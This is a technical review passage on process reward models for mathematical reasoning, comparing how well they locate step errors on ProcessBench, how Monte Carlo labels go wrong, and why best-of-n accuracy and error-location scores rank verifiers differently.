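| PRM | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | All 521 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 0.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
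| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.0 | 18.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.3 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 42.9 | 27.7 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 21.5 | 27.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 26.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 42.9 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 33.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.9 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.6 | 76.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 58.1 |

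Every PRM in the study averages below 30% except the one trained on human labels and the two that Zhang and colleagues released. But GSM8K supplies only 7 of the 521 cases and makes up a quarter of each average, so a single GSM8K solution moves a PRM's average by 3.6 points. The 72-billion-parameter model found two of the seven errors and the 7-billion-parameter model found three, which shrinks the larger model's lead from about 10 points to 4. Skywork-PRM-7B is slightly ahead of EurusPRM-Stage2 on the average but 5 points behind when every case counts equally.

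Low detection rates could simply mean that a PRM is bad at finding errors of any kind. Subtracting these cases from the full ProcessBench results gives a rate for flawed solutions with wrong answers, and the two rates can then be compared. On the MATH subset they are:

| PRM | Training labels | Error located, wrong answer | Error located, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 21% | 10% |
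| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 23% | 14% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 19% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 74% | 77% |

The PRMs trained only on Monte Carlo labels locate errors less often when the final answer is right than when it is wrong, while the others do about equally well in both cases. With only 94 right-answer cases, the smaller gaps could be due to chance, and on Omni-MATH two of the three Monte Carlo PRMs show no gap, though they find few errors there. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that some PRMs' scores depend partly on whether the final answer is right. It also suggests that a right answer does not make errors harder for the best PRMs to find.

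A high detection rate is less useful if the PRM also rejects sound solutions. Ding and colleagues built a test from the ProcessBench solutions with right answers and found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B catches most of the flawed ones but has low precision, so many of the solutions it flags are sound. Based on its published pass rates, it would wrongly flag about 164 of the 1,179 sound solutions with right answers in ProcessBench. Ding and colleagues also observed that overcritical verifiers object to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

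Mang and colleagues tested whether ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, the PRM for long traces, could detect solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps. It had an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.55 for a prompted 4-billion-parameter model that was given a list of the flaw types. Their own model scored 0.69, but it also received a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem.

### How they corrupt Monte Carlo labels

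Monte Carlo labels miss errors that don't change the final answer, like the wrong sum in the arithmetic-sequence problem. Wang and colleagues give another example in their study of false positives. The task is to find b when ∛2 is written as a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)) and all the letters are positive integers. The answer is the integer part of 1/(∛2 − 1). A Qwen model correctly rewrote 1/(∛2 − 1) as ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but then gave its value as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847. Both numbers have the integer part 3, so the model's answer was still right.

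Suppose a completer continues eight times from the wrong value. Seven of the completions round it down to 3, the correct answer, and the eighth does not reach that answer. The soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1, although all seven can reach 3 without correcting the error. If the problem had asked for c instead, a completion that used the wrong value would have answered 3, when the correct answer is 1. The same false statement would then probably have a label close to 0.

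Requiring more completions to succeed before a step counts as correct does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues raised the required share from 1/8 to 7/8, and the resulting PRMs got worse both at best-of-8 and on ProcessBench. A strict threshold still accepts the cube-root error, and it rejects correct steps on hard problems. The *GenPRM* rule, which compares the chance of success before and after a step, does not help either, because the chance hardly changes here.

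Lucky guesses get high labels when each step is labeled by its estimated chance of leading to the correct answer. In one solution from Mang and colleagues, the task is to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed attempts, the model tries f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the correct answer, without deriving it. Most completions from there will state that answer, so the estimated chance of success jumps at the unjustified step.

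Completers can also correct an error outright, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this as a source of wrong labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps with a positive label but a very low success rate act like mislabeled wrong steps in training, because the few successes are incidental. Removing those steps helps when completers rarely recover from an error, but it would keep the cube-root step, which has a success rate of 0.875.

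However, models that start from a planted error typically carry it forward rather than recover, according to *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025). Monte Carlo labels should therefore be more reliable for errors that change the answer. Also checking the steps with a language model, as Zhang and colleagues did for their released PRMs, can remove some of the errors that don't change the answer.

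### When only the answer matters

If a user needs only a number and nobody will read the working, a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps is as useful as one with no errors. Rejecting it can even do harm, because the verifier may then choose a solution with a wrong answer, which counts as a failure in a best-of-n test.

But outside a benchmark the user does not know that the answer is right, and a wrong step is a reason to doubt it.

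A proof may have no separate answer to check, because the argument is itself the result. Pandit and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right on their mostly open-ended problems, yet only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Even for problems with a final answer, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a solution without a complete proof as having limited value to mathematicians. Wrong steps also matter when a solution is used as an explanation, since a student who learns to reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s will get most other fractions wrong.

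The effect of training on flawed solutions with correct answers depends on the stage of training. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for right answers and found that about 30% of those answers continued to come from flawed solutions as its accuracy rose. When they treated flawed solutions as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but reached higher accuracy on AIME. They concluded that flawed-but-correct solutions are useful while a model can rarely produce a sound one. Their method therefore gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed-but-correct one 0 and a wrong answer −1, then compares each reward with the average for the same problem. A flawed-but-correct solution scores above average when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and below average when there are more sound solutions than wrong answers.

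Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with their marking-scheme rewards and compared it with one trained on final answers alone. They sampled 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. With the marking-scheme rewards, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly argued solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Across their evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged these solutions and produced the scores used to train the reward model, so its judgments could be biased toward its own standards, but a comparison with human experts found no such bias.

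## Why best-of-n gains and error location rank models differently

Until ProcessBench appeared, researchers mostly evaluated PRMs by best-of-n, which measures how often the solution a PRM picks has the right final answer. ProcessBench measures how well a PRM locates errors. Zhang and colleagues trained three PRMs that the two tests rank in opposite orders, although one would expect a PRM that is better at finding errors to pick better solutions too.

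### Best-of-n as a test

In a best-of-n test, a program compares the final answer of the PRM's chosen solution with the answer key and ignores the steps. Two reference points help in reading the result. One is the accuracy of picking a solution at random, and the other is the share of problems for which at least one solution has the right answer, often called pass@n. For $Q$ problems, where $c_q$ of the $n$ solutions to problem $q$ have right answers, they are

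$$A_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{c_q}{n}, \qquad A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbb{1}[c_q \ge 1]$$

A verifier that does no better than the first figure is useless, and no verifier can exceed the second. PRMs can differ in best-of-$n$ accuracy only on problems where the $n$ solutions include both right and wrong answers.

In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a general-purpose policy model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 57.4% on seven benchmarks with a single attempt per problem. At least one of eight attempts was right for 72.8% of problems. A large ORM choosing among the eight attempts picked a right answer for 66.5% of problems, so it achieved (66.5 − 57.4) / (72.8 − 57.4), or about 59%, of the possible gain.

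Their main experiments used a stronger policy model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which left less room for improvement. Majority voting over eight solutions averaged 66.2%, and the upper bound was 74.7%. On GSM8K, the two figures were only 1.4 points apart. The eleven PRMs in the study averaged between 61.6% and 69.3% on best-of-8, while their ProcessBench F1 scores ranged from 26.6 to 78.3.

### The label experiment

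Zhang and colleagues trained their PRMs on different step labels, but from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. In addition to the ProcessBench tests described earlier, they tested the PRMs on best-of-8, scoring each response by the product of its step scores.

| Step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* dataset | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
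| Monte Carlo, the team's own solutions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the PRMs in the last three rows in opposite orders. The PRM trained on human labels locates errors far better than the others but is the worst of the three at choosing answers. The PRM in the first row is the worst at both. Comparing the two Monte Carlo rows suggests that more or better data can improve both results, even though changing the type of label improves one and worsens the other.

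A similar reversal appears in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, which used a newer 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B. Training the PRM only on final-answer labels gave a higher best-of-n average than training it only on human step labels (74.2% vs. 72.0%), but a lower ProcessBench average (56.2 vs. 58.3). The best-of-n figures cover six policy models and between 8 and 128 solutions per problem, so they include many more choices than a single best-of-8 test. But the researchers used the last step's score as the solution score, which favors a PRM trained on final answers. They also used only a fifth of PRM800K, and their default mix contained three solutions with final-answer labels for each one with step labels.

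### Whether a one-point gap is real

Best-of-8 scores differ by 0.6 points between Monte Carlo and judge labels, and by 0.4 points between judge and human labels. If exactly one of two PRMs picks a right answer on one problem in ten, the difference between their averages would have a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points, given the sizes of the seven benchmarks. Both gaps fall within that margin, and the full 1.0-point gap between Monte Carlo and human labels barely exceeds it.

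About two thirds of the 1.0-point gap comes from Minerva Math, a benchmark of 272 problems. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 41.9% on it and the one trained on human labels scored 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems. The difference has this much effect because the average gives each benchmark equal weight. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels was slightly ahead.

Training details can matter as much as the source of the labels. In an earlier trial, Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on hard Monte Carlo labels and another on soft ones. Both averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, but they scored 65.5% and 64.4% on best-of-8.

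Results differ even more between teams. *SCAN* tested eight of the same PRMs on new solutions from the same policy model. On the four benchmarks used in both studies, under the minimum rule, the PRM trained on PRM800K averaged 69.2% in one study and 69.3% in the other. But EurusPRM-Stage2, trained only on whole-solution labels, averaged 66.3% and 69.2%. For four of the eight PRMs, the two studies differ by at least 1.5 points. New samples alone would probably not cause such large differences, so the teams may also have run some of the PRMs differently.

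The exact order of the three label sources on best-of-8 is therefore uncertain. It is much clearer that a 16-point lead on ProcessBench brought no measurable lead on best-of-8.

### What each test rewards

The rankings differ partly because best-of-n counts a solution with flawed steps as a success if its final answer is correct. The cube-root problem described earlier is to find the integer part of 1/(∛2 − 1), which is about 3.847. Suppose the policy model writes only two solutions, and two PRMs give them the invented scores below.

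| | Solution P | Solution Q |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 1/(∛2 − 1) | 3.31758 (wrong) | 3.847 (right) |
| Final answer | 3 (right) | 4, by rounding up (wrong) |
| Lowest step score, PRM judging correctness | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Lowest step score, PRM predicting the final answer | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The first PRM detects both errors but scores Q slightly higher, so it selects the wrong answer. The second misses the error in P and selects the right answer. On ProcessBench, the first PRM would get both cases right and the second would get only one.

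Rejecting a flawed solution that reaches the right answer doesn't lower the best-of-n accuracy of a PRM that judges correctness if the pool also contains a sound solution that the PRM identifies. The conflict between the two measures should therefore matter most on hard problems, where sound solutions are rare and a larger share of right answers comes from flawed reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-n scores are inflated because process reward models give high scores to solutions with right answers but wrong steps. As evidence, they report that the three label sources rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and on the ProcessBench cases of this kind. This result fits their explanation but doesn't show how many of the solutions picked in the best-of-8 test were flawed.

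Best-of-n also requires only that a PRM rank solutions to the same problem, whereas ProcessBench applies one threshold to many problems. Suppose a PRM that predicts whether the final answer will be correct scores two solutions to a hard problem, and its lowest step score is 0.30 for the sound solution and 0.10 for the wrong one. Ranking by lowest score would select the sound solution, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag an error in both. The PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels shows this weakness on ProcessBench, where it passes only 41.3% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels.

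The position of the error also doesn't matter for best-of-n. With the minimum rule, a wrong solution gets the same low score whether the PRM flags the faulty step or the one after it. *SCAN* makes a related argument about training, that Monte Carlo labels give a coarse signal of whether a whole solution is good, while labels from a strong judge show where it went wrong.

A verifier's best-of-n score also depends on how it compares solutions. Zhang and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to act as a critic, marking each step right or wrong, and picked the solution with the highest share of right steps. This method averaged 65.3%, below majority voting, even though QwQ-32B-Preview locates errors better than the PRM trained on PRM800K. When the model compared solutions in pairs, in a knockout tournament of seven comparisons, it averaged 67.6%. Right-or-wrong marks probably produce many ties,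 since every solution with no flagged step gets the same perfect score.

### Low scores on the final step

When a solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, the lowest step score has the most influence on which solution is chosen. Zhang and colleagues recorded where that score fell in all the best-of-8 solutions. For four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, it fell on the final step more than 40% of the time. If every step were equally likely to have the lowest score, the final step of an eight-step solution would have it 12.5% of the time. The final step's share was much lower for the team's own released PRMs.

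The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs select responses largely by whether the answer looks right, as an ORM does. The researchers attribute this to developing PRMs to do well on best-of-n, which does not measure how well they judge the intermediate steps.

Monte Carlo labels could produce the same pattern without that tuning. At the final step nothing remains to complete, so the label depends only on whether the answer is right. A PRM that has learned to predict these labels should therefore give a wrong solution its lowest score at the final step, or at whichever earlier step made the correct answer unreachable. About a third of the policy model's answers are wrong. If the lowest score fell on the final step in all of those solutions and in one eighth of the others, it would fall there in about 42% of solutions overall.

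The judge's labels can also depend on the final answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) compared PRMs trained on labels from a judge that could see the reference answer with PRMs trained on labels from a vote over repeated checks of each step, made without the answer. Voting gave the better PRM, with an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench compared with 66.4. The gap was larger, 65.7 to 63.2, for PRMs that write out their reasoning. *ScalePRM* attributes this to a judge that knows the answer accepting wrong steps in solutions that reach it and rejecting sound steps in those that don't. The differences are small, so this effect can explain only a little of the disagreement between best-of-n gains and error location.

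Best-of-8 scores depend little on a model's ability to check steps. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, averaged 68.9% on best-of-8, close to the 69.3% of their best PRM. To test the ORM on ProcessBench, they used it to score the partial solution ending at each step. Its F1 was 38.9, about half the PRM's 78.3.

### How the aggregation rule changes the choice

The rule for combining step scores can reverse a PRM's preference between two solutions. The scores below are invented.

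| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.40, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.805 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.825 | 0.75 |

B ranks higher by minimum, product and mean, while A ranks higher by last score. If the scores estimate whether each step is correct, B is the better choice, because A's second step is probably wrong and no later step can make it right. If they estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer, A is better, because its chance was low after step 2 but is now very high, while B's has fallen at every step.

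Multiplying step scores can penalize a solution more for being long than for containing a doubtful step. If every step scores 0.97, a 10-step solution gets 0.74 and a 30-step solution gets 0.40. A 10-step solution with nine steps at 0.97 and one doubtful step at 0.55 gets 0.42, so it would rank above the 30-step solution. The length penalty is appropriate if each score really is the probability that the step is correct given the earlier ones, since a longer solution has more steps that could be wrong. It is a flaw if the PRM gives 0.97 to steps that are almost certainly correct, because splitting the same reasoning into more steps can then lower its score.

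Zhang and colleagues recommend using the product or minimum of the step scores for PRMs trained on human or judge labels, and the last step's score for those trained on Monte Carlo labels. Their best-of-8 averages support the first recommendation better than the second.

| PRM | Training labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
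| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

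Using the last step's score is the worst rule for all three PRMs trained on human labels or on labels that a judge agreed with. But it is the best rule for only one of the four PRMs trained purely on Monte Carlo labels, partly because of MMLU STEM, a multiple-choice benchmark. Without that benchmark, it would be the best rule for three of the four, though only narrowly for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B. With a larger policy model, it is the best rule for none of the four.

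*SCAN* also trained its PRMs on Monte Carlo labels, after correcting some of their noise. Its larger PRM scored 70.1% with the minimum step score and 68.9% with the last, while its smaller one scored almost the same with either rule. The best rule for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels therefore can't be reliably predicted from the label type, and users would do better to compare rules on a separate set of problems.

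Changing the rule shifts the score of RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B by 1.8 points, more than the gap between label sources in the main experiment. Using the minimum would raise the PRM trained on human labels from 64.9% to 65.6%, almost level with the 65.9% that the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels got with the product. The Monte Carlo PRM might also improve with another rule, so this comparison doesn't show which PRM is better.

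### Training labels that help with both

Consensus filtering, the method behind the released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, keeps a training solution only if Monte Carlo labeling and a judge locate the first error at the same step. In the cube-root example, Monte Carlo labeling would probably miss the error in solution P, but a good judge would flag it, so the filter would drop P. It would keep Q, since both methods would identify the rounding as the error. The filter also drops solutions in which a correct step is so hard to continue from that every completion fails. In most of the remaining solutions, a step gets the same label whether it is judged by its correctness or by its chance of leading to the right answer.

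When Zhang and colleagues filtered their 860,000 solutions, the resulting PRM scored well above the Monte Carlo PRM on ProcessBench and roughly matched the PRM trained on the judge's labels for all the solutions. Best-of-8 results hardly changed. On a larger set, filtering removed half of the 3 million solutions and improved both results. Hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones on both tests after this filtering, though the two had differed little before it.

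The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered data, scores 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. It beats majority voting on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.4 points. All four PRMs in the label experiment averaged lower than majority voting.

*SCAN* tested whether cleaner Monte Carlo labels make the filter work better. With about 100,000 training solutions and QwQ-32B as the judge, ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave 69.0% on best-of-8 and 52.5 on ProcessBench. Cleaned labels raised these scores to 70.3% and 60.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on 15 times as much data, scored 70.1% and 73.5. It was almost 13 points better than the cleaned-label model at locating errors, but no better at choosing answers.

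The two kinds of information can also be combined without filtering. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also trained a PRM on step labels and final-answer labels together. This PRM averaged 74.4% on best-of-n, about the same as with final-answer labels alone, but its ProcessBench score rose to 65.8, 7.5 points higher than with step labels alone. The PRM estimates how likely each step is to introduce an error or repair an earlier one, so a final-answer label can affect what it learns about the steps leading to that answer.

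### When the rankings agree

Song and colleagues compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 accuracy for seven PRMs, using solutions to MATH and OlympiadBench problems written by QwQ. The standard deviation was 6.40 points for the PRMBench scores and only 0.81 for the best-of-8 scores. Somers' D, a measure of rank correlation, was −0.05. It is the number of pairs of PRMs in the same order on both tests, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs that can be compared. In the published figures, 10 of the 21 pairs are in the same order, 10 are in opposite orders and one is tied on PRMBench.

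A correlation from only seven PRMs has a margin of error of roughly ±0.6, so the result does not rule out a moderate positive relationship. The study's main example of disagreement also depends on which solutions the PRMs rank. Math-Shepherd-7B beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on best-of-8 by 74.3% to 73.4%, despite scoring 18.5 points lower on PRMBench, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B won by 67.6% to 64.2% on the solutions that Zhang and colleagues used.

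Across a wider range of PRMs, the two kinds of test agree fairly well. The linear correlation between best-of-8 and ProcessBench averages is 0.84, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' published figures for eleven PRMs. It falls to 0.33 without the two released Qwen PRMs, which are well ahead on both tests.

The same calculation for eleven PRMs in *SCAN* gives 0.82. The figure falls only to 0.71 without the two PRMs that learned from much larger judges, but it is 0.34 for the ten PRMs that the study also tested with a Llama policy model. ProcessBench can therefore help identify a PRM that is much better than the others, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar PRMs will choose more correct answers.

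*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models on whole responses rather than steps, which is closer to best-of-n, and has a similar overall correlation. Its average score had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy when the same models chose among 16 responses on other benchmarks. Its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. The correlation was weaker for instruction following and factual recall. Agreement therefore also depends on whether the benchmark and the intended use require similar skills.

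There is less evidence outside text-based mathematics. *MPBench* (2025), which tests reasoning about images as well as text, includes both best-of-n and error location. Models did much better at best-of-n and at finding all the errors in a solution than at finding the first error. This suggests that finding the first error is harder, but a difference in average scores does not show whether the same models do best on each task.

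For tool-using agents, Fan and colleagues found that language models that judged steps more accurately also tended to be more accurate on whole runs, but some models with similar accuracy on whole runs differed markedly on steps. They also tried a two-stage form of best-of-n that first filters runs by their judged outcome, then uses the step judgments to choose among the rest. This improved results for every agent they tested, but even the best selection method remained well below the upper bound of 77.4%.

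## Process against outcome reward models

Step labels cost much more than final-answer labels, so a PRM is worth training only if it outperforms an ORM at something. In the first two large comparisons, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found little difference between the two on grade-school math problems, while Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that the PRM did clearly better on harder ones.

### Grade-school problems, 2022

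Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter policy model on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, then sampled 96 solutions to each test problem. They chose among these by majority voting or by voting weighted by a reward model. For each method, annotators checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers.

| Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
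|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models did much better than voting but hardly differed from each other. The gap between them was about nine of the 1,319 test problems for final answers and about two of the 200 solutions for steps. Disagreement among annotators was much larger than the gap for steps. The ORM's 4.4% error rate falls to 0.6% if two annotators must both see an error, and rises to 8.3% if one is enough.

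The paper is better known for a larger improvement, in which the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work that prompted a different model, PaLM-540B, with a few examples. The 3.4% comes from a policy model that Uesato and colleagues trained with an ORM's scores, and they also used an ORM to choose its answers. The improvement therefore does not compare an ORM with a PRM. The same procedure with a PRM gave 3.8%.

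The PRM in this study was also trained largely on outcome labels. The researchers had only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM, which had learned from roughly 680,000 solutions (96 for each of about 7,100 problems). The table therefore compares an ORM with the same kind of ORM after a little extra training on step labels.

That ORM had already learned something about whether steps were correct. Its predictions after each step matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was supposed to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to make the outcome wrong.

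Outcome labels led to more reasoning errors when they were used to train the policy model directly. A policy trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer had a similar final-answer error rate under majority voting to one fine-tuned on worked solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But 19.8% of its right answers had a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the fine-tuned policy. Using an ORM to choose among its solutions reduced that share to 12.4%, and using the ORM during training as well reduced it to 5.5%.

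### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues built their policy model, ORM and PRM from the base version of GPT-4. The policy model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems when choosing among all 1,860. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

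The PRM also scored highest on recent exam questions, which could not have been in the models' training data. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
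| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Overall, the PRM led the ORM by about 21 questions. The ORM did worse than voting on all three AP exams and beat voting overall only because of its results on the AMC contests.

These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM had. The PRM's solutions were more informative because the researchers had picked wrong ones that looked convincing. In a separate experiment, they estimated that picking solutions this way was as useful as having 2.6 times as much data. The ORM's labels also counted solutions as correct when flawed reasoning reached the right answer.

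To remove these differences, the researchers ran a second comparison with much smaller models and used the large PRM in place of human annotators. They labeled the same solutions in three ways. Consider a six-step solution with an error in step 3 that still reaches the right answer:

- Checking the final answer labels the whole solution correct.
- An outcome label from the large PRM marks the whole solution wrong, without giving the position of the error.
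- Step labels from the large PRM mark steps 1 and 2 correct and step 3 wrong, and leave the rest unlabeled.

In a best-of-500 test, step labels produced the best reward model at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large PRM produced a better reward model than labels based on final answers. The solutions were identical, so step labels must have outperformed the large PRM's outcome labels because they show where the error is. Lightman and colleagues explain that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking another one wrong gives an ORM little information. A step label also shows how much of the solution was sound.

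This is the strongest evidence in the study for step labels, but the labels were unusually good. They came from a large PRM trained on PRM800K. The experiment did not compare final-answer labels with the noisier step labels available to someone without such a model.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the 2022 result to scale. In their small-model experiments, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as the 2022 study had.

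### A strong ORM on both kinds of test

The large ORM that Zhang and colleagues tested nearly matched their best PRM on best-of-8, although its ProcessBench F1 was 38.9, only half the PRM's. The small number of solutions might explain the near tie. In the 2023 study, the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions, $n$, so one would expect a smaller lead with only eight. A ceiling on the scores doesn't explain the near tie, because both models were more than 5 points below a perfect verifier.

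The ORM's low ProcessBench score is weak evidence about outcome labels in general, because the comparison used two released models that were not trained on matched data.

An F1 of 38.9 can be consistent with the 85% agreement on steps in 2022. The solutions in that test averaged 5.6 steps, so if the ORM's mistakes were independent, it would get every step right in only $0.85^{5.6}$, or about 40%, of solutions. Most ProcessBench problems are also much harder than those in the 2022 test.

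### Fourteen subjects

Both founding studies were mainly about mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four verifiers across 14 subjects, including law and health. Two were classifiers, an ORM and a PRM. The other two were generative models that wrote out their verification before giving a judgment, one on the whole solution and the other on each step.

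They began with mathematics, training on PRM800K and choosing among 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. The PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier. Both generative models beat both classifiers, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM. The comparison of classifiers may favor the PRM because only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a right answer. Lightman and colleagues had avoided training an ORM on PRM800K alone for this reason.

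For the other subjects, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general language model, supplied the step labels. The ranking changed:

| Verifier | Mathematics | Fourteen subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Generative ORM | Best, narrowly | Best |
| Generative PRM | Close second | Worst |
| PRM classifier | Third | About level with the ORM classifier |
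| ORM classifier | Worst | About level with the PRM classifier |

The pattern held for three base models. The generative ORM also came first on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative models beat the classifiers, and the generative ORM matched or beat the generative PRM, depending on the policy model.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the PRMs' poor results, one of which is label noise. When they flipped some of the PRM800K step labels at random, the PRM classifier got much worse. Noise could therefore explain why it lost its lead, but a labeling model's real mistakes are unlikely to be random.

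The generative PRM tolerated random noise well, so the researchers looked for another cause and found one in how its training data was filtered. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. If the model writing the checks agrees with the labels on 95% of steps, a correct 5-step solution passes this filter 77% of the time, and a correct 20-step solution only 36%. The generative PRM therefore learned mostly from short solutions. It also had only about 94,000 training examples, compared with 172,000 for the generative ORM, whose checks had to match just the final-answer label. However, improving the labels and loosening the filter kept more solutions without improving the results, so the filtering may not be the main cause.

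### Errors that add up over long solutions

The other explanation is that a PRM's errors accumulate. If the score of a solution is the product of its step scores, its logarithm is a sum, and the error in the logarithm is the sum of the errors at each step. Let $\delta_t$ be the log of the PRM's score for step $t$ minus the log of the true probability. For a solution with $T$ steps, Lee and colleagues prove that

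$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\Big)^2\right] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the least average variance of the step errors. Errors can be correlated only between steps at most $k$ apart, and $\rho$ limits how far such errors can cancel. If the errors are independent and unbiased with a variance of 0.01, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 after 10 steps and 1.9 after 40.

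For ORMs, the corresponding bound does not grow with length. But the proof assumes that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit regardless of solution length, so the contrast partly follows from that assumption. The proof also uses the product of the step scores, whereas the PRM classifier in the experiments used the minimum, though this choice made little difference to the results.

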